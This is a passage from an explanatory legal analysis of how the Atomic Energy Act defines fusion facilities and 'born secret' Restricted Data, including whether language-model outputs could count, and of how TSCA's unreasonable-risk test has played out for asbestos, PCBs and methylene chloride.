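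Under agreements with the NRC, many states license radioactive materials, and they have regulated laboratory fusion devices for more than 25 years. The choice of category therefore also determined which government a company must apply to. In June 2026 the Washington Department of Health gave Helion two licences for its Orion plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026), Helion says this makes it the first company in the world with the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion power plant.

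Tennessee's fusion-specific regulations took effect on June 9, and the state announced a licence for Type One Energy on August 31. The company plans a prototype and then a 400-megawatt plant called Infinity Two on the site of a former coal plant near Oak Ridge, with full operation by 2034. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026) calls Tennessee the first state to issue a licence under a framework specifically for fusion machines. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) describes it as the first state licence since the NRC published its proposal, but Helion had already received one.

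Because the 1954 wording was general, the NRC did not have to argue over whether it could regulate fusion at all. But companies could not tell from the wording what to build or whom to ask for permission. They learned that only from a Commission decision in 2023, fourteen years after the 2009 statement, and a later act of Congress.

### A listing for one company

The NRC acted faster when a single applicant needed an answer. SHINE Medical Technologies wanted to make isotopes for hospital scans by splitting uranium in a liquid solution. An accelerator supplies the neutrons that start the fission. The solution is "subcritical", meaning it cannot keep a chain reaction going, so the process dies away when the accelerator is switched off.

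The NRC's regulations had defined a utilization facility as essentially a nuclear reactor, which sustains a chain reaction. SHINE's units would not, so they fell outside the regulation, even though they would contain enriched uranium and fission products, as a small research reactor does. The statute's definition was broader and allowed the NRC to add such equipment by rule.

SHINE applied for a construction permit in 2013. In October 2014 the NRC added the company's units to the definition of a utilization facility through a direct final rule, a short procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. In approving the rule, the NRC's commissioners (2014) said it would allow the staff to conduct the licensing review efficiently and effectively.

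The listing is extremely narrow. NRC's *Definition of a Utilization Facility* (2014), a correction published in November, describes the units by reference to one application, docket number 50-608. A competitor with a similar machine would need its own rule. This narrowness kept the NRC from covering laboratory equipment by accident and suited an industry with one applicant, but it would work much less well with fifty applicants.

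The decision also makes the treatment of fusion look less automatic. According to World Nuclear News, fusion plants fall outside the reactor rules because they use no special nuclear material and cannot sustain a fission chain reaction. SHINE's units cannot sustain a chain reaction either, but the NRC still brought them under the facility rules. The units do use enriched uranium, and the NRC thought a facility licence would handle their hazards better.

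### Information that is secret from the start

Congress took a different approach to information, defining Restricted Data in section 11 as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142. The Act of 1946 had a very similar definition. Congress added the word "design" in 1954 and has not changed the wording since, only the paragraph's letter within section 11.

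Information can be Restricted Data without any official deciding to classify it. Most other government secrets require that decision, and the government must own the information, have produced it or otherwise control it. If a physicist works out a new way to compress plutonium, the idea is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, no matter who employs the physicist or whether any official has heard of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

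Section 224 punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that either result will follow. Merely having an idea that counts as Restricted Data is not a crime. Section 232 lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens.

Read literally, the definition covers nearly everything in a course on nuclear engineering, since reactors use special nuclear material to produce energy. The government makes the definition workable by declassifying information. Section 142 requires the Commission, and now the Department of Energy, to continuously review the category and release whatever it can publish without undue risk to national security. Officials released most information about civil power reactors in the 1950s, and the Department has since kept a running record of what it has declassified.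 That record supplements the Act's broad definition with a list of what people may say.

Data can also stop being Restricted Data without becoming public. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons into Formerly Restricted Data, which remains classified despite its name. Congress later amended the Act to let them move some weapon-design information back, but left the definition of Restricted Data unchanged.

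The definition of Restricted Data is narrower than "all data" suggests, because two of its three branches apply only to "special nuclear material". Nobody has added neptunium to the list of such materials, so a method for separating it would be Restricted Data only if it concerned weapons. Data on a fusion power plant that uses no plutonium or enriched uranium likewise fall outside the energy branch. If the NRC ever used section 51 to add a material to the list, it would expand both what is secret and what requires a license.

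### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the Act's wording came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no access to classified documents, had worked out much of how a hydrogen bomb operates from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The Department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued.

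In *United States v. Progressive*, the magazine argued that the information in its article was already public and that the First Amendment protected its right to publish. The government answered that some of the concepts had never been public, and that combining public facts in a new way could reveal a secret. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, holding that the statute's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered publication in a magazine and was not too vague to apply to this article. He doubted that the article would enable just anyone to build a bomb, but thought it might help a country get one sooner. He considered a temporary loss of press freedom less serious than even a small contribution to nuclear war.

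The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, the appeals court dismissed it without deciding the constitutional question, and the magazine published the article in November.

The case is weak authority for the born-secret principle because it consists of one trial judge's preliminary ruling. It is better evidence of how the principle works in practice. Congress did not have to amend the Act to deal with Morland, since the 1954 wording already covered an outsider working from public sources. But that wording did not keep the information secret. The government saw the article before publication only because drafts had gone out for checking. One reached George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, who passed it to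 the Department after failing to persuade the magazine not to publish, and the editors sent the Department another. The lawsuit then gave other amateurs reason to think Morland was on the right track.

### Private inventions and AI

The Department of Energy has also applied the definition to inventions made without government involvement. In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The United States and Australia signed an agreement on the technology in 1999, and in June 2001 the Department classified certain information about it as Restricted Data. Enriching uranium produces special nuclear material, so data on how to do it falls within the second branch of the definition, whoever paid for the research.

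This had some precedent in the early 1970s, when the Atomic Energy Commission asserted control over laser fusion research that KMS Industries, a Michigan company, was funding itself. Both episodes are uncomfortable for private firms because a firm's own staff can end up needing a security clearance to discuss what the firm has discovered.

Language models again raise the question of whether Restricted Data includes information that did not come from the government. Suppose a user asks a model about weapon design and receives a correct detail that no government has released. The detail is arguably Restricted Data, because the definition requires neither a human author nor a secret source. One could reply that a model trained on public text only rearranges what is already public, and that its mistakes, however confident, are not data about weapons. But the government's position in the 1979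 Progressive case, that a new combination of public facts could be secret, weakens the claim that rearranging public text is exempt. The appeals court never ruled on that position.

Even if a model's output is Restricted Data, no one has necessarily committed a crime. A model is not a "person" as section 11 defines the word, so a prosecutor would have to charge the developer or the user and prove intent or reason to believe that harm would follow. An earlier warning about the model's answers would put a developer in a much worse position.

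A developer also has no good way to check whether an answer is Restricted Data. Its staff would have to compare the answer with information they are not allowed to see, and officials who do have access are instructed not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public. One way around this is to work with the government. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a filter for nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons stockpile. Anthropic reported that the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

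A filter of this kind reduces the danger but does not settle what is legally secret. If a model can produce Restricted Data on request, a court might also have to decide whether the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, count as Restricted Data. Declassification under section 142 does little to help, because officials release information by subject after weighing the risk of each release, and a developer cannot list for them everything its model might write.

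## How does the Toxic Substances Control Act decide that a use is dangerous?

In 1954 Congress could name the materials that mattered for nuclear weapons. It could not list the dangerous industrial chemicals in 1976, because companies were selling tens of thousands of chemicals and inventing more every year, and most had never had a thorough safety test. Congress could say only that some of them "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", so it made unreasonable risk the general test of TSCA and left EPA to determine which chemicals met it.

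TSCA's test is a general principle, but for most chemicals it forbids nothing until EPA acts. A firm can keep selling a solvent that EPA would surely find dangerous until EPA issues a rule or order. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of a weapon, by contrast, has bound everyone from the start. If a chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before EPA could finish a rule, section 7 of TSCA lets EPA go straight to a court, which can order a recall.

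### What counts as a chemical

Section 3 of the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2023), govinfo's compilation of the amended text, defines a chemical substance as any substance "of a particular molecular identity". The definition includes elements, natural substances and the products of chemical reactions, so water qualifies. This breadth does little harm because the definition determines only what EPA may examine.

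Congress then cut the definition back with a list of exclusions:

- mixtures, although EPA can still restrict them under section 6
- tobacco and tobacco products
- source material, special nuclear material and byproduct material, as the Atomic Energy Act defines them
- firearms and ammunition
- pesticides
- food, food additives, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices

TSCA excludes tobacco and nuclear materials regardless of their intended use. It excludes a substance as a pesticide, food or drug only when a firm makes or sells it for that use. The same liquid can therefore be a "chemical substance" under TSCA when sold for one use but not when sold for another. About 35% of the methylene chloride produced each year goes to pharmaceutical uses, which TSCA does not cover, according to EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024).

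TSCA's nuclear exclusion uses terms defined in the Atomic Energy Act and its regulations. A change to those definitions can therefore narrow EPA's authority without an amendment to TSCA. In 2005, Congress classified certain radium-226 sources as byproduct material, which presumably removed them from TSCA's coverage.

### Weighing risk against cost

Congress has never defined "unreasonable risk". In 1976 the House committee responsible for the bill described it as a balance, weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against what society would lose if EPA restricted the chemical. Section 6 of the original Act therefore required EPA to consider a chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of a rule, including its effects on small businesses and innovation.

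Even after finding an unreasonable risk, EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. If a solvent was injuring workers in badly ventilated workshops and a warning label would protect them well enough, EPA could not impose anything stricter. To justify a ban, it needed evidence that a label, a limit on concentration and a rule about working methods would each not be enough, and it had to be ready to defend each comparison in court. A federal appeals court relied on this requirement in 1991 when it struck down most of EPA's ban on asbestos.

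### The inventory

TSCA treats new chemicals differently from existing ones and uses a list to distinguish them. Section 8(b) required EPA to compile an inventory of the chemicals that companies made or processed in the United States, and a chemical is "new" if it is not on the inventory. EPA published the first version in 1979, with about 62,000 entries.

A substance's place on the inventory showed only that somebody had been making it, not that it was safe, and listed substances stayed on the market without any review. Congress had in effect used newness as a proxy for danger. This was a poor proxy, since an old solvent can be far more toxic than the new one that might replace it. The choice makes more sense as a practical matter, because EPA could not have reviewed 62,000 chemicals at once, and taking them off the market in the meantime would have shut down much of American industry.

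### New chemicals

Section 5 requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, intended uses and likely exposure, along with any health data the company holds. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 more days.

The company does not have to test the chemical before it sends the notice, unless EPA has separately required tests under section 4. To require tests under the original Act, EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment would have substantial exposure to it. EPA therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide better evidence. If EPA did not act before the review period ended, the company could begin production.

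Once production starts, EPA adds the chemical to the inventory, and other companies can make it too. But EPA may have cleared it with only one use in mind. For example, an additive might be harmless inside a sealed gearbox but dangerous to breathe, and a second company might put it in an aerosol can.

EPA deals with such cases through a significant new use rule. EPA names a use in the rule after considering the expected volume and how far the use would change or increase exposure. Anyone who wants to start that use must first notify EPA and wait, as if the chemical were new. In effect, the rule lets EPA list uses, including ones nobody has tried yet. But EPA must either anticipate a particular use, such as the aerosol can, or describe the approved use and treat every other use as new.

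Section 5 also lets companies make small quantities of a chemical for research without sending a notice, provided they tell the researchers about any known risk. EPA can exempt chemicals for test marketing as well.

### Existing chemicals

For a chemical already on the inventory, EPA has to make a rule under section 6(a). It can choose one or more measures from this menu:

- ban the chemical, restrict it or cap the amount that companies make or sell
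- do the same for one particular use, or for that use above a set concentration
- require warnings and instructions
- require companies to keep records, monitor or run tests
- regulate how businesses use the chemical
- regulate how businesses dispose of it
- make manufacturers notify customers and the public, and replace the product or buy it back

EPA can also confine a measure to particular places. This range of measures gives it much finer control than a choice between permitting and prohibiting a use. But a finding of danger doesn't determine which measures EPA should pick, and in 1976 Congress required it to choose the least burdensome.

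### PCBs, a ban by name

In section 6(e), Congress itself banned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) rather than trust this process to deal with them. PCBs are a family of oily, long-lasting compounds that manufacturers used to insulate electrical equipment. From the start of 1978, nobody could make, sell or use them except in a "totally enclosed manner". Manufacture had to stop altogether in January 1979, and distribution in July 1979.

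Section 6(e) banned the manufacture and distribution of PCBs without requiring EPA to prove that they were dangerous or to compare a ban with a label. Anyone who wanted an exemption had to petition for it. EPA could grant one, generally for no more than a year, if it found that no unreasonable risk would result and that the petitioner had tried in good faith to develop a substitute. A lack of evidence therefore keeps PCBs off the market, whereas in an ordinary section 6 case it leaves the chemical on sale.

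Although Congress had named the substance, it still needed the general test and an agency to handle exceptions. EPA could allow a use that was not totally enclosed if it found no unreasonable risk, and it defined "totally enclosed" by rule to mean that any exposure would be insignificant. Congress has since added one other substance to section 6 by name, elemental mercury, but only to stop federal agencies from selling or transferring their stocks.

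### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which became law in June 2016, kept the words "unreasonable risk", but EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It must also consider groups that face greater exposure or are more easily harmed, such as workers, children and pregnant women.

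This makes "unreasonable risk" an odd phrase, because people usually call a risk unreasonable after comparing it with the benefits of taking it. The amended Act does not replace that comparison with a numerical threshold. EPA has used its own benchmarks, such as a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 for workers, so the test still depends heavily on judgement.

EPA still considers cost when it chooses among restrictions. It has to publish the expected costs and benefits of a rule and consider whether feasible substitutes will be available for any use it bans. But the restrictions must go far enough that the chemical "no longer presents" the unreasonable risk, and Congress has repealed the requirement to choose the least burdensome ones. If a respirator rule and a ban would both remove the unreasonable risk, EPA can choose the cheaper one. If only the ban would remove it, EPA must impose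 the ban whatever it costs, unless the use qualifies for an exemption.

Congress also specified that EPA has to evaluate a chemical's "conditions of use". These are the circumstances in which, as EPA determines, people intend to make, process, distribute, use or dispose of the chemical, are known to do so, or can reasonably be expected to do so. EPA therefore has to consider future activities, but only as far as it can reasonably foresee them.

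Under the original Act, EPA could leave an existing chemical alone indefinitely. Since 2016 it has had to work through a sequence with deadlines:

1. EPA takes nine to twelve months to rank a chemical as high or low priority. If it still lacks enough information to justify a low ranking after a short extension, it must rank the chemical high.
2. A high ranking starts a risk evaluation, which EPA must finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension.
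3. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year of the evaluation and issue a final one within two.
4. Any ban in the rule must begin to apply within five years, apart from uses that EPA exempts.

The first three steps can take six years, or eight if EPA uses all the extensions the Act allows. EPA had to have evaluations of at least 20 high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, and it must designate another whenever it finishes one. At twenty every three years, or about seven a year, EPA would need some 9,000 years to get through the first inventory. However, companies have stopped making many of those chemicals, and most of the rest would probably never rank as high priority.

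Congress provided a quicker route for some chemicals that are toxic, last a long time and build up in living things. EPA had to propose rules for them within three years, without a risk evaluation, and the rules had to reduce exposure as far as practicable. Congress selected these chemicals by their scores in a 2014 EPA work plan, so the group is fixed and chemicals invented later cannot be added.

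A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because EPA has not objected to its notice. EPA must first make one of three findings. If it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, EPA must ban or limit it. If EPA has too little information, or if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or will involve substantial exposure, EPA must issue an order that restricts production or use enough to protect people. The company can proceed without restrictions only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. The notice requirement is now close to a specific permit on Biber and Ruhl's spectrum.

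Section 6(g) lets EPA exempt a particular use from a rule for a limited time. EPA must find that the use is critical or essential and has no feasible safer alternative; that compliance would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure; or that the chemical offers a substantial benefit to health, the environment or public safety compared with the alternatives. EPA can therefore consider, for individual uses, factors it had to ignore when judging the risk.

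### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride shows how the amended Act works on a single chemical. It is a solvent that evaporates quickly, and businesses have used it in paint strippers, adhesives and degreasers. It can damage the liver and cause cancer, and a high dose can stop a person breathing. EPA counted 85 deaths between 1980 and 2018 from its use in removing paint, gluing and cleaning, 74 of them at work. Some of those who died were trained workers whose respirators did not protect them.

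In June 2020 EPA judged 53 conditions of use of methylene chloride separately and cleared some of them. In November 2022 it replaced those judgements with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. It also stopped assuming that workers always have suitable protective equipment and wear it properly. EPA had changed its view of the conditions in which people use the chemical, which was no more toxic than before.

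The final rule of May 2024 prohibited 40 of the 53 conditions of use and allowed the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). It banned every consumer use that an earlier rule had not already covered, and most industrial and commercial uses. EPA (2024) said in a webinar that substitutes existed for most of the banned uses.

Anyone continuing a permitted use had to follow a workplace programme, with air monitoring and an exposure limit of 2 parts per million averaged over eight hours, compared with the workplace regulator's existing limit of 25. The permitted uses included laboratory work and making a refrigerant, plastics and separators for lithium-ion batteries. The main thing they had in common was evidence that users could meet the limit. In many of the factories the solvent circulated inside closed equipment, and in one plastics process the operators sat in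 a separate control room.

EPA had proposed to ban several of these uses, including plastics manufacturing, because it lacked that evidence. Companies then sent in process diagrams and air measurements, and EPA moved the uses to the permitted group. Whether a use was permitted therefore depended heavily on whether companies had the data and submitted it. Small workshops would have found it harder to do this than chemical companies.

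EPA's methylene chloride rule drew fine distinctions between permitted and banned uses. A business could use the solvent to strip paint from an aircraft's landing gear, because other methods might damage parts that are prone to corrosion and critical to safety, but not from the aircraft generally. It could use the solvent to melt two pieces of acrylic into one, but not as an ordinary adhesive. EPA acknowledged that someone would have to decide from the facts whether a particular aircraft part was critical to safety and sensitive to corrosion, so even a detailed list left borderline cases of the kind Hart called the penumbra.

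EPA delayed the ban by five years for furniture restorers working on wooden pieces of artistic, cultural or historic value, such as the podium at the John F. Kennedy library, because other strippers could ruin the wood. Many of the alternatives were also flammable, a serious hazard in a workshop full of sawdust. The delay did not cover ordinary furniture. NASA received a ten-year exemption for emergency uses under section 6(g).

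EPA estimated that the rule would cost about $37 million a year, not counting the cost of businesses closing. It estimated the benefits it could express in money at about $25 million, not counting the benefits of preventing liver disease and most harm to the nervous system. That gap would have given opponents a strong argument under the 1976 text that the risk was not unreasonable, but the 2016 text did not let EPA consider cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

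The rule lasted a little over two years. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, cancelled both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk and sent them back to EPA. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the court held that EPA's risk assessment was arbitrary, lacked substantial evidence and did not meet the Act's requirement to use the best available science. The court did not find methylene chloride safe, but TSCA's general test can restrict an existing chemical only through a valid EPA rule, so the 2024 bans and workplace limits lapsed. EPA's *Risk Management for Methylene Chloride* confirms that companies no longer have to follow them. The workplace regulator's limits still apply, as does EPA's separate 2019 ban on supplying the solvent for consumer paint strippers.

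## What has the Toxic Substances Control Act banned in practice?

Methylene chloride is one of the few chemicals already on sale that EPA has tried to ban from most uses. Between 1976 and 2016, section 6 restrictions reached only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, out of about 62,000 on the first inventory. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, names them:

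- PCBs, which Congress itself banned in section 6(e), leaving EPA to write the detailed rules and exceptions.
- Fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkanes, a group that includes the ozone-destroying gases known as CFCs. In 1978 EPA banned their nonessential uses as propellants in spray cans.
- Dioxin. In 1980 EPA stopped the Vertac Chemical Company from removing certain contaminated wastes from its plant in Jacksonville, Arkansas, and made anyone else planning to dispose of such waste give 60 days' notice.
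- Asbestos, which EPA banned from most products in 1989.
- Hexavalent chromium. In 1990 EPA banned it from water-treatment chemicals for the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems.

The Congressional Research Service (2009) also counted five, as did GAO's 2013 report *Chemical Regulation*. EPA added none before Congress amended the Act in 2016.

Of the five, only the restrictions on PCBs and chromium and a small part of the asbestos rule remained in force. A hazardous waste regulation replaced the dioxin rule in 1985, EPA dropped the spray-can rule in 1995 because the Clean Air Act had made it redundant, and a court cancelled most of the asbestos ban. In 1984, EPA had also restricted four new chemicals used in metalworking fluids because they could form a carcinogen when mixed with nitrites.

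A low count does not prove that the law failed, since nobody knows how many of the 62,000 chemicals deserved a restriction. Congress also meant TSCA partly to fill gaps left by other federal laws. If another federal law could adequately address a risk, EPA could not use section 6 unless it found that doing so was in the public interest. The Congressional Research Service noted that some people saw EPA's record as a success and others saw it as a failure. But EPA had reviewed only about 2% of the chemicals on the first inventory by 2005, so the low count does not mean that it had found the rest safe.

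### Ten years of work on asbestos

Asbestos seemed easy to regulate because its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and EPA had more than a hundred studies to draw on. The agency announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, proposed a choice of measures in 1986 and issued the final rule in July 1989.

The rule would have ended most uses of asbestos in three stages. It would have banned asbestos in flooring, clothing, roofing felt and all new uses in 1990, in most brakes in 1993, and in pipes, shingles, coatings and the remaining car parts in 1996. EPA left out a few uses that had no substitute, such as rocket engines. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

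Companies that made asbestos products sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court objected to how EPA had justified the ban. It did not doubt that asbestos was dangerous, and it rejected the companies' arguments that EPA should not have treated all types of asbestos alike or used TSCA for a problem that involved many industries.

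EPA had compared only two situations: no further regulation under TSCA and no asbestos manufacture at all. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not estimated how many lives a warning label or stricter workplace rules would save, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked EPA to reduce risk to zero. They read the duty to choose the least burdensome adequate measure to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option, calculate its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the mild one was inadequate.

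The court read section 6(a) as listing measures in order of severity, from a ban down to the mildest. This reading is open to question, because the last item on the list includes making manufacturers replace a product or buy it back, which could easily cost them more than a label.

The court also objected that EPA had refused to assess the dangers of substitutes. The main replacements for asbestos pipe would be iron pipe and pipe made of PVC, a plastic made from a known carcinogen. Older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and an engineering study commissioned by EPA could not establish whether replacement brakes without asbestos would be safe. One of the study's authors expected the extra deaths from skidding to outweigh any benefit to health. The judges said EPA did not have to test every substitute but had to respond when somebody produced credible evidence that one was harmful.

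EPA also made a procedural error. It lacked exposure data for some jobs and decided, only after the public hearings had closed, to use data from similar jobs instead. This raised the number of deaths it expected to prevent from 120 to 168, and nobody outside the agency had a chance to challenge the data.

Finally, the court went through EPA's own estimates product by product:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
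|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

The figure for gaskets depended heavily on the borrowed data. Without those data, the ban would have been expected to save fewer than seven lives, at more than $30 million each. In a footnote, the judges observed that swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill more than a dozen Americans over the same thirteen years, over twice the number of deaths that EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

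These were the weakest parts of the rule. Across the whole rule, EPA's estimates work out to about $2 million to $5 million per life saved. Brakes accounted for nearly three quarters of the benefit, and the court called EPA's work on them its most impressive. It suggested that a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles might have survived if EPA had first considered milder measures. EPA also understated the benefits by counting only lives saved before 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to develop. The court criticised this because EPA then relied on the uncounted lives to defend very high costs.

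The court upheld the ban on products that companies had stopped making by July 1989 and on uses of asbestos that nobody had yet invented. The companies argued, with some justification, that EPA could not weigh the costs and benefits of products that did not exist. The judges answered that section 6 covers a chemical that "will present" an unreasonable risk. The court therefore kept the most open-ended part of the rule and struck down the bans on particular products that people were still buying.

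### PCBs, where the burden ran the other way

EPA did not have to prove that PCBs were dangerous before the ban took effect, and American production ended on time. Monsanto, the only American manufacturer, had already stopped production in 1977 and had begun limiting its sales several years earlier.

The ban worked less well on PCBs that already existed. GAO reported that about half of all PCBs ever made had been thrown away or escaped into the environment before EPA issued its disposal rules. PCBs break down very slowly, and EPA let owners keep using much of the electrical equipment that contained them. Concentrations in Great Lakes fish have fallen substantially since the 1970s, though many states still advise people to limit how much of certain fish they eat. The ban probably caused much of this decline, but Monsanto's earlier limits on sales would have reduced pollution anyway.

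The Environmental Defense Fund also challenged the PCB rules as too lenient. EPA had classed many transformers and similar equipment as "totally enclosed", and had exempted materials with less than 50 parts per million of PCBs. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that EPA lacked the evidence for either decision. The PCB rules became stricter as a result, whereas EPA's lack of evidence for its asbestos ban led a court to overturn that ban in 1991.

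Congress could name PCBs because they were a notorious family of chemicals with a single American manufacturer, which is true of very few others. Even so, it kept addressing hazards one at a time after adopting a general test. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), it added separate titles to TSCA for asbestos in 1986, radon in 1988, lead in 1992 and formaldehyde from wood products in 2010. Several of these titles set up inspection or information programmes without banning anything, but each dealt with a substance that Congress did not want to leave to section 6.

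### Why was the count so low?

People have blamed the vagueness of "unreasonable risk", a lack of data and money, the least-burdensome requirement, hostile judges and the burden of proof. These explanations overlap, but some fit the record better than others.

Vagueness is the least convincing. EPA officials did tell GAO that the standard was hard to meet, but the asbestos case did not turn on any doubt about whether asbestos could be dangerous enough. EPA also managed to use very similar words for new chemicals, which it could restrict if they "may present" an unreasonable risk. By 2005 some action had followed on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted:

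- Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after EPA said that it planned to impose controls.
- EPA issued orders requiring workplace controls or tests for over 1,200 chemicals.
- EPA required fresh notice of any significant new use for about 570.

That is roughly one new chemical in nine, compared with one existing chemical in 12,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because "may present" is easier to prove than "presents", and a withdrawn notice is not a ban. But incentives differ too. A company with a new chemical has no customers to lose and often gives up when EPA asks for expensive tests, while a company that already sells a chemical has a strong reason to sue.

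Lack of information was an obstacle. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on six basic measures of toxicity and of what happens to a chemical in the environment, for 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. Only 7% had data on all six, and 43% had none. EPA could order tests, but officials told GAO that each order took two to ten years to complete, and by 2005 EPA had required tests for just 185 chemicals. In 1980 EPA also had only enough staff and money to start two or three control actions a year on existing chemicals. These shortages help explain why EPA did so little before the asbestos ruling, but they don't explain why it lost that case. EPA had plenty of evidence about asbestos and lost because it had not studied the alternatives to a ban.

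The least-burdensome requirement made that sort of study compulsory. A witness told Congress that the process the court had set out "may well be impossible". Yet the requirement had been in the Act since 1976, and EPA still completed its chromium rule in 1990. The rule covered one use of one kind of product, so there were few alternatives to compare. The requirement seems to have hindered broad bans far more than narrow ones.

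Congress had told the courts to strike down any section 6 rule not supported by "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most regulations face. The Fifth Circuit applied that test, though it could have asked for less than a full calculation for every regulatory option. EPA's caution after 1991 was partly its own choice, because the court sent the rule back and explained what was missing. EPA could have done the extra work on brakes and tried again. Instead, as Rothschild (2024) recounts, it gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under TSCA, while officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades over why the rule had failed. Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the duty to weigh costs against benefits.

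The burden of proof mattered most, since the other difficulties hurt EPA only because it had to prove its case before anything changed. EPA officials told GAO that the costs of a restriction are usually easier to document than the risks of a chemical or the benefits of controlling it. An agency that must prove the benefits will therefore tend to lose close cases. Restrictions were much more common where the burden lay elsewhere, as with PCBs, or was lighter, as with new chemicals.

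GAO had suggested several ways to lighten this burden. Congress could replace "unreasonable" risk with "significant" risk, let EPA act when a chemical "may present" a risk, relax the substantial evidence test that courts apply, or repeal the least-burdensome requirement. In 2016 Congress repealed the least-burdensome requirement but kept the substantial evidence test.

### The rules made since 2016

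In March 2019, EPA banned methylene chloride in consumer paint strippers, its first restriction on an existing chemical in almost thirty years. Environmental groups thought the rule should have covered commercial strippers too, and industry objected to the ban on sales by retailers. In *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021), the Second Circuit upheld the retail ban as a reasonable way to remove the risk to consumers and held that it was too early to rule on commercial uses.

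In January 2021 EPA restricted five chemicals through a quicker process that Congress had provided for persistent chemicals. EPA did not have to prove the risk under this process, and it finished the rules three years before the first rule that relied on a new risk evaluation. It had also moved faster on PCBs, where it did not have to prove the risk either.

The ordinary process was slower. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had decided the scope of its first ten risk evaluations on time but then missed all but one of the later deadlines for those chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning. Besides the methylene chloride rule of May 2024, the process produced four rules by the end of that year:

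| Chemical | Rule published | What had to stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | March 2024 | Imports for chlorine plants at once; replacement car brakes after six months; most sheet gaskets after two years | Existing chlorine plants for five years, or up to twelve for a company converting several; gaskets at one federal nuclear site until the end of 2037 |
| Trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent | December 2024 | All uses eventually, most within a year | Making one refrigerant for eight and a half years; longer for some other uses, with workplace protections |
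| Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent | December 2024 | All consumer uses and many commercial ones, mostly within three years | Dry cleaning for up to ten years; some industrial uses indefinitely, under an exposure limit |
| Carbon tetrachloride, used to make other chemicals | December 2024 | Several uses that companies had mostly abandoned | The main uses, including making refrigerants, under an exposure limit |

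These rules brought the number of existing chemicals that EPA had restricted since 2016 to ten, twice the total for the previous forty years. Some of the new bans changed less than they appear to. The asbestos rule covers only chrysotile, the one type that companies still imported. By 2024 only eight chlorine plants in the United States still used raw asbestos, because lawsuits, other regulations and better substitutes had eliminated nearly all other uses. The ban therefore cost far less than it would have in 1989.

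The trichloroethylene rule had a wider reach. EPA (2025) listed oil refineries and makers of plastics and medicines among the potentially affected industries. The Ohio Chemistry Technology Council was among the groups that sued.

### Challenges and reversals

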